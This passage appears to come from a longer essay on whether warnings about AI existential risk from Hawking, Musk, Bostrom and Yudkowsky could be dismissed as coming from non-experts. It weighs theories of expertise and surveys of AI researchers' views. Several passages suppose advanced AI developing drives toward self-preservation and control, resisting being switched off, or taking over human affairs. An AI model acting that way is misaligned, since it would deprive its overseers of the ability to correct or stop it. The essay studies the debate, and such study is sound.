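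The theory also raises the question of which specialism is relevant. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) argues that most AI researchers are the "wrong experts", because specialising in computer vision or knowledge representation, for example, does not make them experts in safety. A software developer is not necessarily a security expert, and someone who knows all about cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. If Yampolskiy is right, the rule that made Hawking a layman also applies to many of his critics, since a specialist in image recognition who gives an opinion on superintelligence is speaking outside their field.

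However, AI safety may not have been a real specialism at the time. Collins and Evans see no reason to consult astrologers, even though astrologers have a skill that outsiders lack. They say people have to decide whether a field has anything to offer before deciding who is good at it. They admit they have little to say about the first decision, beyond suggesting that a genuine field is continuous with established science. In 2015 safety researchers had no superhuman machine to study. Michael Littman, a computer scientist quoted at length in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), compared the work to designing airbags "before we've thought of the idea of cars". He objected to proposing specific safety mechanisms, but not to raising awareness or exploring the possibilities.

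Littman's comparison fairly described some of the work, but the field had links to established AI. Russell, Legg, Leike and Christiano worked in both safety and mainstream AI, and the latter two later helped create a standard method of training language models. Safety was therefore a real specialism, though young and uneven, and some of its members also had contributory expertise in AI.

The most direct test of the second premise would be to compare how well practitioners and others have predicted the course of AI. Armstrong and Sotala's analysis, which Brooks cited, came close to doing this and found no difference between experts and non-experts. This evidence is about timing rather than danger, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that working in AI gives people a clear view of its distant future. Practitioners do have authority on what present systems can do and why they fail, but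 the premise becomes weaker as questions move further from those subjects.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

Most people who read about the dispute could not judge the technical points for themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice in this position can ever have good reason to trust one expert over another. He thought so, and listed five kinds of evidence that might help:

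- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what third parties think of their competence, including their formal credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Working in the field falls under the third heading on this list, so it is at most one consideration among several. The other headings do not clearly favour either side. Brooks, for instance, attacked only the idea of malevolent machines, which left Bostrom's argument largely unanswered. Counting expert opinions is useful only if the experts have thought for themselves. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that even a thousand of them add nothing to his word. People who choose a career in AI safety tend to believe in the danger beforehand, and people who choose a career in AI presumably expect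 good to come of it, so agreement within either group is weaker evidence than it seems.

Both sides also have financial interests that count against their credibility. Yampolskiy points to the salaries, funding and stock options of people who develop AI, and compares the industry's assurances with those tobacco companies once gave. But people whose institutes depend on donations for research into AI risk also have something to lose if the risk turns out to be small. Nobody on either side has a track record of predicting human extinction.

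Goldman also distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert knows the true answers to a field's main questions. In the weak sense, an expert knows the evidence and what the field's leading people make of it. Nobody could yet say who was an expert on AI risk in the strong sense, because nobody knew the answers. But people could check who knew the arguments, and by that standard Bostrom and Yudkowsky were experts, while a distinguished roboticist who had not read the arguments was not.

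### The four men, one at a time

Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for cases where people who are competent in one field pass judgment in another without its evidence or skills. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested these claims and found no such effects.

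Trespassers usually believe their skills will carry over to the other field, and sometimes they are right. In a 1941 experiment in Cincinnati, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target, which appeared to be in a different place because water bends light. The experimenters explained refraction to half of the boys. When the depth of the target changed, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it again. Their knowledge transferred because the second task had the same underlying structure as the first. Ballantyne remarks that with some other liquid, "all bets are off". He concludes that trespassers should usually lower their confidence, but he also describes ways to avoid trespassing. People can learn the second field, or confine themselves to their own part of the question. They can make their conclusion conditional on what the other field shows. Or they can work with someone from that field,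 whose criticism gives them something like permission to enter it.

Hawking wrote the Independent article of May 2014 with Russell, so a leading practitioner stood behind its claims about AI. Hawking and the other two physicists who co-wrote it were qualified to claim that no physical law prevents a better computer than the brain. In his BBC interview seven months later, he was speaking alone when he said that a machine would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. Black-hole physics has no bearing on that claim, and there is no sign that he had spent long enough among AI researchers to acquire interactional expertise. He did say only that AI "could" end the human race, which was more modest than some headlines. The objection that he lacked expertise is therefore sound for the interview, but readers had better reason to take the article seriously, mostly because Russell co-wrote it.

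Musk might claim what Collins and Evans call referred expertise. The manager of a large physics project, for example, cannot do every specialist's work but can direct it sensibly if he or she has done similar work before. Musk wrote software for his first company in the 1990s and has run engineering firms ever since, so he probably knew how to manage an AI project, but that is not the same as understanding the science. One physicist complained to Collins that after two years a project manager still did not know what it meant to detect gravitational waves with their instrument.

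Musk had ample opportunity to acquire interactional expertise through DeepMind, OpenAI and Tesla, but he left no technical writing to show that he had, and specialists such as Domingos publicly doubted it. When he told the governors that he had seen the most advanced AI and that they should worry, he was asking them to trust his judgment on the subject where he had done least to earn that trust. He deserved more trust when he said that shareholders would not let a company slow down alone, because he had run companies for two decades and few AI researchers had as much experience with shareholders.

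Bostrom was trespassing much less than his critics supposed. He contributed to the philosophical steps of the argument, and philosophy was his field. He also tended to state his claims conditionally, as Ballantyne recommends. The orthogonality thesis, for instance, concerns only what is possible. He had studied AI at university and worked alongside technical researchers, and two established AI researchers, Russell and Etzioni, took him seriously. That is good evidence of interactional expertise. The objection to his expertise therefore has little force, except where he went beyond conditional claims and suggested how machines would actually develop. It is also irrelevant to Müller and Cannon's criticism that his argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, a mistake that a philosopher can make as easily as anyone else.

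Yudkowsky had no credentials, but this should not count against him if Collins and Evans are right that experience can confer expertise. He had worked on the question for well over a decade. However, his technical papers concern idealised agents, which reason perfectly towards a fixed goal, while DeepMind and Google built neural networks, which learn from data and need not have a fixed goal. His conclusions should transfer to neural networks if the two share the same underlying structure, but not otherwise. Nobody had settled this by 2017, so his word alone could not count for much on how real systems would behave. He had still contributed to the theory of how an ideal reasoner with a given goal would act.

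The third premise is thus true of Hawking, nearly true of Musk, and wrong about Bostrom. Whether it is true of Yudkowsky depends on what counts as "doing AI".

### Testimony and argument

Even if the objection succeeded completely and none of the four men's word was worth anything, their argument would still need an answer. It is often reasonable to discount someone's testimony because of who they are, but it is a fallacy to dismiss their argument for the same reason. Goldman imagines a stranger in the street who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether to believe it depends a good deal on whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. But if the child then writes out a proof, anyone able to follow it can ignore the child's age.

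Musk's remark about what he had seen was pure testimony, since the governors could not check it. Bostrom's book is nearly all argument. Hawking's answer to the BBC was a prediction supported by a sentence or so of reasoning, which puts it somewhere between the two.

The distinction is less clear for a layperson, who cannot check every step of an argument. Goldman separates an expert's exoteric statements, which an outsider can assess, from the esoteric ones, which only specialists can. Almost anyone can see why a machine with a goal would have reason to stay switched on, but hardly anyone outside computer science can judge whether a program could keep improving its own design or would soon run into limits. Newspaper readers had to trust somebody on that second question, so the non-practitioner objection still has force there. A careful critic would have said that the public should ask AI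 researchers about self-improvement, and would also have had to report that two of them, Russell and Legg, took the possibility seriously.

How much doubt justifies ignoring a warning also depends on the size of the possible loss. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) states the rule that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss of *L*, and investigating it would take resources worth *C*, then investigating is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. The probability threshold is therefore *C*/*L*, which shrinks as *L* grows.

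Price uses commercial aviation as a guide to how low the threshold should be. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the rate is roughly one accident in ten million flights. He treats that as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that might end the species. He concludes that anyone, including an AI researcher, must be extremely sure of being right before setting the danger aside. Price was criticizing a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, but his argument applies equally to the critics of 2014–2017. Learning that someone doesn't work in AI might be a good reason to halve one's confidence in their warning, but it could not reduce a probability of one in a hundred to one in ten million.

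This reply supports investigating a danger on weak evidence, but believing in the danger or imposing the regulation Musk wanted would take stronger evidence. The reply also faces the objection known as Pascal's mugging: if tiny probabilities of enormous harm always deserve attention, anyone can command attention by describing a large enough harm. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. His answer therefore still depends on who counts as an expert.

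His main example also helps the other side, because the people who did the work judged the danger better than those at a distance. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had argued for hours that the launch was too dangerous, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated the risk at closer to one in 100.

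### Yudkowsky against deference

Yudkowsky gave a more general reply in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book published in November 2017. He asked when an outsider can reasonably expect to know better than the recognised experts. He thought the answer was almost never for some questions, such as the price of a widely traded share, because anyone who spots an error in the price can make money by correcting it. Other institutions offer no such reward for correcting errors. He argued that the Bank of Japan had kept money too tight for years, at great cost to the country, and that its leaders lost nothing by being wrong. An outsider who followed dissenting economists could therefore do better than the bank. He also described treating his partner's winter depression with far more lamps than the standard treatment used, after finding no sign that any researcher had tried it.

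The book's main examples are not about AI, but its reasoning would apply there too. In 2015 an AI researcher could earn a reputation by publishing results or making products, but not by being right about the danger of machines that might be fifty years away. Unlike a share price, the field's opinion on that danger had therefore not been tested by people with something at stake, and an outsider did not have to defer to it automatically.

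This shows that experts can be wrong in predictable ways, but not that a particular outsider is right, since cranks also believe that the experts have bad incentives. Yudkowsky recognized this problem and advised readers to test their judgment with bets and small experiments. He could see whether the lamps worked, and what happened to the economy when the Bank of Japan changed its policy. There is no comparable test for a prediction of human extinction. In the case of the bank, he was also siding with some economists against others, so he still faced Goldman's problem of choosing between experts.

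### Why outsiders may still misjudge the danger

The best case for the objection is that people outside AI tend to misjudge what AI systems can do, and the argument for danger depends on what they can do. This has little to do with credentials. Brooks made this case in 2014. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote him as blaming the worry on the "fundamental error" of confusing real advances in one part of AI with the far harder task of building a mind with feelings and a will. Those who warned of the danger did not claim that a dangerous machine would need feelings. But it would need very general competence, and an outsider could easily overestimate how much of that a program had.

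Two public demonstrations in 1984 suggest how such mistakes happen. In July the British electricity board crashed a high-speed train into a flask of the kind used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that if this did not convince them, nothing would. In December two American government agencies crashed an airliner in the California desert to test a fuel additive meant to prevent fires. The aircraft burned, and newspapers declared the additive a failure. Collins and Evans report that other experts disputed both conclusions. The organisers of the train crash had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon and the rails beyond the point of impact. If left in place, either might have made the collision worse. In the desert a steel pylon had torn into one of the engines, the fire was less severe than it looked, and some passengers could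 have escaped. Viewers who did not know these details could not judge what the tests had shown. The same may have been true of people who watched DeepMind's program win at Go and concluded that machines were about to overtake them.

This is a serious argument, and it is a reason to discount what Hawking and Musk said about the pace of AI. But it gives no reason to think that outsiders always exaggerate. The public in 1984 seems to have doubted the chairman's claim about the flask, and it underrated the fuel. Practitioners also misjudged AI, as Poggio did over machines that describe pictures.

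Sociologists have also studied how confidence varies with distance from a technology. Scientists at the centre of a dispute hear every counter-argument, so they are slow to become certain, while colleagues one step away hear a shortened version and make up their minds sooner. Collins and Evans describe this with the phrase "distance lends enchantment". Donald MacKenzie found a more complicated pattern in his study of nuclear missiles, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy had doubts because they knew how many assumptions had gone into them. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the figures were the most confident. Those furthest away, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, were again highly doubtful. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty among the committed users the certainty trough.

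If AI follows MacKenzie's pattern, one would expect to find investors and executives in the trough. Musk was both, which is a reason to suspect that he overrated the technology. But the pattern does not support practitioners who were sure that there was no danger, since people at the centre should be the least sure. An AI researcher who felt certain about the next hundred years was either an exception to the pattern or not at the centre on that question.

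It is unclear whether AI follows this pattern. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues reported on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (March 2026). They cite MacKenzie and conclude that their results support the idea that distance lends enchantment, because "there is more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology". But the survey mainly shows that researchers' opinions vary widely, which is different from uncertainty, because each member of a deeply divided group can still be certain.

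Testing MacKenzie's idea would mean asking people at several distances from AI how sure they are. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers with the British public, and researchers in companies with those in universities, but they had no separate group of investors or executives who might be in the trough. They compare rates of "don't know" on only one question, about the use of public data to train AI, and 25 per cent of the public chose that answer, against 5 per cent of researchers. That result is consistent with MacKenzie's pattern, which allows for doubt far from the centre, but not with the simpler idea that certainty grows with distance.

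### The same objection from the other side

People who feared AI also questioned their opponents' competence. On 23 July 2017, eight days after Musk's speech to the governors, a Facebook user asked Mark Zuckerberg in a live video about Musk's warnings. Zuckerberg said that he did not understand people who talked up doomsday scenarios, and called this "pretty irresponsible". Two days later Musk replied on Twitter that he had discussed the subject with Zuckerberg and that Zuckerberg's understanding of it was "limited".

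Musk's reply, like Hassabis's, was the non-practitioner objection in its vaguest form, and neither man said what his opponent had got wrong. It was also a strange objection to make against Zuckerberg. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg had published research on AI, but Zuckerberg had spent part of 2016 programming an AI assistant for his house, and he employed LeCun to run a large research laboratory. By Brooks's standard of getting things to work, he had at least as good a claim to expertise as Musk. Musk may have meant that Zuckerberg did not know the arguments about long-term risk, which is a fairer complaint, but he could have made it clearer by briefly stating some of those arguments.

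Yampolskiy turns the objection on the critics more systematically. When they say that many safety researchers do not write code, he answers that nobody has to work in a laboratory to understand the danger of a pandemic from biological weapons. Yet he also complains that "professional atheists", psychologists and web developers get a hearing in the debate, and says that their lack of formal training in the area should count heavily against their opinions. The reference to web developers is to Maciej Cegłowski, a prominent critic of the fear of superintelligence.

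The two positions are consistent if the relevant expertise is in AI safety and not in programming. But Yampolskiy's rule weakens his own side more than he seems to notice. Hardly anyone had formal training in AI safety in 2017, and Yudkowsky had no formal training in any field. Yampolskiy illustrates the rule by observing that people listen to doctors about cancer and ignore business executives, but the same standard would require them to ignore Musk about AI.

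## What AI researchers themselves believed

Critics who dismissed these figures as non-practitioners often also claimed that people who did work in AI were not worried. In March 2015, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* said that few of them were particularly worried about runaway superintelligence. Its evidence was the opinions of three researchers. Dileep George, a co-founder of Vicarious, in which Musk had invested, thought the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public. LeCun stressed how hard it would be to create human-level AI. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, said that his colleagues did worry about "the fear-mongering", which might put off investors and students. He also feared that someone who believed the claims might attack researchers.

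In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States. Among other things, he asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered this question thought the risk was negligible, most of the rest thought it substantial, and a few overwhelming. Müller and Bostrom (2016) mentioned Michie's poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, where they reported a larger poll of their own.

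### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and asked when it would arrive. They then told respondents to assume that it would exist at some point and asked, "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Respondents divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives the average probabilities, leaving out the neutral outcome and combining the two good ones.

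| Group | Replies | Good or extremely good | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 41% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 53% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 61% | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 60% | 13% | 8% |
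| All | 170 of 549 | 52% | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom gave the total for the two bad outcomes as 31 per cent, which their abstract rounds to "about one in three". This figure is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed, because about two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and these groups were the most pessimistic. The most-cited authors, who are a better test of the claim in Popular Science, gave 21 per cent to the two bad outcomes together and 60 per cent to the good ones, so they were optimistic on the whole but saw a real chance of disaster.

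Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute, discussed the survey in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014). He quoted the 8 per cent from the most-cited group rather than the more alarming number. He also warned against relying too heavily on any such survey, because AI scientists are experts at building systems, not at long-term forecasting.

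The figures also depend on the instruction to assume that the machine would exist. Someone who thought there was an even chance of ever building it, and an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe if anyone did, would put the overall risk at 4 per cent. Most respondents would not have needed to reduce their answers by half, since only 28 of the 170 said that the probability of such a machine would never reach 90 per cent.

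People who thought the subject foolish may also have declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused because he thought the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom wrote again to press 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered. Those three did not expect human-level AI notably later than the earlier respondents did, but three replies are too few to show whether skeptics were less likely to answer.

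### What a list of names can show

In May 2015 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander responded to several articles that had quoted the same few unworried researchers. He listed worried ones in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He included only people who worked in AI and had made several strong statements about a singularity in the near future, extreme risk from superintelligence, or both. They also had to be full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or well-respected scientists at large companies.

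Ten living researchers met his conditions, and he added Turing and Good. The list included Russell, McAllester, Legg and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton had warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". Jürgen Schmidhuber, a leading designer of neural networks, had called Russell's concerns reasonable. But because the rule said "or both", the list also included people who were not afraid, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed the prospect.

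Alexander's list of ten names disproves the claim that no serious AI researcher took the danger seriously. It doesn't show how common the concern was, because Alexander chose people for their opinions. He could have compiled the same list whether nearly everyone else in the field agreed with them or nobody did. Estimating a proportion requires choosing people before learning what they think, and counting those who disagree. The Popular Science article has the same defect, and so does the signature list of any open letter.

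Alexander worried that rival lists would suggest two hostile camps. He thought sceptics and believers mostly agreed, since both said human-level AI was far off, a few bright people should start work on the problem, and nobody should ban AI research. He quoted LeCun as saying that people should think about an AI uprising and plan precautions, however remote and improbable. Horvitz of Microsoft, whom newspapers often presented as a sceptic, thought the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small.

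Alexander's account was a useful correction to the newspapers, but it understated the dispute. Brooks saw no need for anyone to start work on the problem of malevolent AI, while Musk wanted regulators involved. Alexander did acknowledge one serious disagreement. Some people expected machines to pass human ability gradually enough for researchers to deal with problems as they arose. Others feared a jump so sudden that only work done beforehand would help.

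### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni wanted better evidence than anecdotes, so in March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are chosen for major contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent. No one chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never.

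Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He combined the Fellows who had answered "never" with those who had answered "more than 25 years", and described both answers as putting superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reported this as the view of 92 per cent of experts. It also quoted one anonymous Fellow, who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to compare him to Donald Trump.

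But Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous. The replies support the headline only if nothing more than 25 years away can be a threat. Researchers' views on when superintelligence would arrive did not determine their views on what it would do. Kurzweil expected it fairly soon and looked forward to it, while Russell expected it later and thought it might be disastrous. Russell was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted his reply as evidence that researchers were not worried, even though he was one of the best-known researchers who were.

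Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni's reasoning would also justify ignoring climate change, and that he could as easily have announced that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough, and he thought the experts in his own survey gave too little weight to late dates. The two surveys also had similar results on timing. The most-cited authors in Bostrom's survey gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of human-level machines, so they too would mostly have told Etzioni that superintelligence was more than 25 years away.

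For evidence about danger, Dafoe and Russell returned to the survey of the most-cited authors. More than half of those who replied had given at least a 15 per cent chance to the two bad outcomes combined. Dafoe and Russell did not mention that only 29 people had replied, so this majority could be as few as 15. Even if all 71 who did not reply saw no danger, at least 15 of the 100 most-cited people in AI would still have thought that human-level machines carried a substantial risk of a bad outcome. If the 71 thought like the most worried respondents, the number would be above 80. The survey therefore rules out the possibility that hardly any leading researchers were concerned, but it does not show whether most of them were.

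Etzioni's poll shows something about danger, but much less than he claimed. Twenty of the 80 Fellows thought superintelligence would never exist and so could not consistently fear it, which means they rejected the warning outright. The answers of the other 60 show only that they disagreed with anyone who thought superintelligence was imminent. That disagreement matters for how urgently people should act, and it was a fair reply to some of the newspaper coverage.

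In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison of Bostrom to Trump and said he had already apologised to Bostrom by email. He maintained that scientists should judge the risk by data and that his article had supplied some. He did not defend the inference that superintelligence is not a threat if it is far off.

### The survey of 2016

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, were already running a larger survey in 2016 with Dafoe and two others. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, just over a fifth. Grace and her colleagues had no say in who attended these conferences, so their sample was more representative than most of Müller and Bostrom's samples. Each person received a random selection of the questions, according to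 AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

The results appeared in a paper in May 2017, two months before Musk addressed the governors. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would have "extremely bad" long-run effects, with human extinction as the example. Bayesian Investor's *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017) remarked on how divided the respondents were over whether this risk made the problem important to work on. They had read a passage in which Russell argued that a capable machine with a badly specified goal could be dangerous. About 70 per cent considered this at least a moderately important problem, but 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

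These answers are a little strange if taken literally, since a one-in-twenty chance of extinction would be among the most important facts about any technology. The respondents may have thought, as Brooks and Etzioni did, that the danger was too distant for present work to help. They may also not have thought very hard about the number. Writing on Slate Star Codex, Alexander noticed a similar puzzle in their forecasts. They expected AI research to be the last of the listed occupations to be automated, in about 80 years, but expected the automation of all human jobs to take about 125 years. He wondered which job would take another four decades to automate, and suspected that the wording of the questions had influenced the answers.

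The survey is still the best evidence of what ordinary machine-learning researchers thought during the dispute, and it partly supports both sides. Most researchers did not expect superintelligence soon or consider it a priority, as the critics said, but any critics who meant that researchers thought the danger was imaginary were wrong.

### Later surveys and their critics

AI Impacts repeated the survey on a much larger scale in 2023, with 2,778 researchers taking part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of the participants, 1,321 estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent, and their mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high numbers. The mean answer to a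 version of the question limited to the next hundred years was 14.4 per cent.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, objected that many of the questions took the point of view of someone already worried about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran a rival survey at University College London (UCL), complained that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as people who can see into the future. They said it also leaves researchers no room to describe the risks of AI in other terms.

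Framing probably affected the answers. A researcher who had never considered the matter might write "5 per cent" to mean "unlikely", making the average look more considered than it was. But respondents could type any number, including zero, so the question did not force anyone to express concern. The criticism is stronger against the precise figures than against the broad finding that many researchers would not rule out a catastrophe.

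The choice of respondents may matter more than the wording. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She had ignored her own invitation because she seldom answers strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that replies came disproportionately from junior people and those keen to be heard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of this effect. An audience at Harvard was asked nearly the same question before an event on the subject, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times that of the AI researchers. People who attend an event on existential risk are evidently not typical, and the same may be true of people who answer a long questionnaire about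 it.

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. The response rate was 7.6 per cent, and the team analysed 4,260 completed surveys. To avoid leading respondents, they asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. About 11 per cent named malicious use, 10 per cent misuse, 9 per cent misinformation and 7 per cent jobs. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Karanam, one of the team, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey "suggests not".

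The survey does not support that answer. It shows that few researchers put extinction first, which does not mean that few were concerned about it. A researcher could, without contradiction, tell AI Impacts that the chance of extinction was 5 per cent and tell UCL that misinformation worried them most, particularly if they thought the misinformation had already arrived.

The 3 per cent figure also depends on how the team defined its categories. Another 4 per cent of the answers were about keeping AI under human control or aligned with human values. Smaller shares were about superintelligent or sentient systems, AI safety in general, and people losing their power to act. Together with existential risk, these categories add up to 12 per cent, more than the share for malicious use. That total is an upper limit, because the team could put one answer in up to three categories and some of the answers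 may have had nothing to do with catastrophe. Karanam herself conceded that the 3 per cent figure gave an incomplete picture, since a larger group was worried about control.

The UCL survey is better evidence about researchers' general attitude. Only 9 per cent of its respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the British public in an official survey. But such optimism often goes with concern. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits. The most-cited authors had expressed a similar mix of views to Müller and Bostrom more than a decade earlier.

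### Did the researchers know the argument?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out whether researchers who dismissed the danger had more often studied the argument for it or never encountered it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers.

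Most respondents (77 per cent) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent thought that people generally overstated those risks, and 42 per cent thought that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at science than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. Some respondents must have agreed with both the first statement and one of the others, so agreement that researchers "should be concerned" cannot always have meant great alarm.

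Field also asked how well they knew certain terms. Only 21 per cent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is Bostrom's name for step 4 of the argument for danger. Field says in his abstract that only 21 per cent had *heard* of the term, but this is a mistake. His detailed results show that 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it.

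Those who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. This would embarrass critics who told outsiders that they did not know the subject, but the evidence is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers in the sample knew the vocabulary from their work and were by far the most concerned, so they may have produced much of the correlation.

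Two other results count against Field's explanation. He gave respondents one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then asked for their opinions again. If ignorance were the main obstacle, an explanation by Russell should have changed some minds. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. One short passage, however, can only partly make up for not knowing a whole literature. The second result is that 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so many researchers had met the idea, or worked it out, without knowing Bostrom's name for it.

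### Hinton, Bengio and the warnings from inside

The most visible change of opinion came in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed the mild open letter of 2015, but neither was then known for warning of human extinction, and Bengio had complained of fear-mongering. In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio began warning publicly around the same time. Both signed a one-sentence statement that May saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

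*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects well-known people's estimates of the probability of disaster, though they did not all mean the same thing by disaster. Bengio's estimate is 20 per cent and Hinton's is 10 to 20 per cent. Musk's is similar, at 10 to 30 per cent. Yudkowsky's is above 95 per cent, and LeCun's is below 0.01 per cent.

Hinton and Bengio had no new credentials in 2023, but they now thought superintelligence might come sooner, because programs could suddenly do things that both men had expected to take decades. This bears on Etzioni's argument. If researchers had been calm in 2016 because they had reasons to think superintelligence would be safe, faster progress should not have disturbed them. Hinton's explanation suggests that he, at least, had been calm because he thought the danger was far away.

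In January 2026, speakers in a House of Lords debate cited Nobel and Turing prizes in support of the warnings. Hinton has both, and Bengio has the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. A decade earlier, critics had used credentials in AI as a reason to discount the danger. The prizes show that some leading AI researchers are afraid, but not that the fear is correct. LeCun, who received the Turing Award jointly with Hinton and Bengio, does not share it.

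In 2026 the warnings spread well beyond a few famous names. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than anyone can understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. In September, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

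These are also lists and quotations, so they cannot show what most researchers think, though the newest survey comes closer. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Some may have been concerned about unemployment or cyberattacks rather than extinction, but the result is far from the mood that Popular Science described in 2015.

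### What is left of the objection

The critics' claim that people in AI were not worried was too strong even at the time. Surveys from the period support the narrower claim that, in 2015, most AI researchers thought superintelligence was decades away, expected AI to do more good than harm, and preferred to work on other things. But the surveys also suggest that many of the same researchers saw a small but far from negligible chance of catastrophe, so the critics could not fairly present the fear as a layman's misunderstanding.

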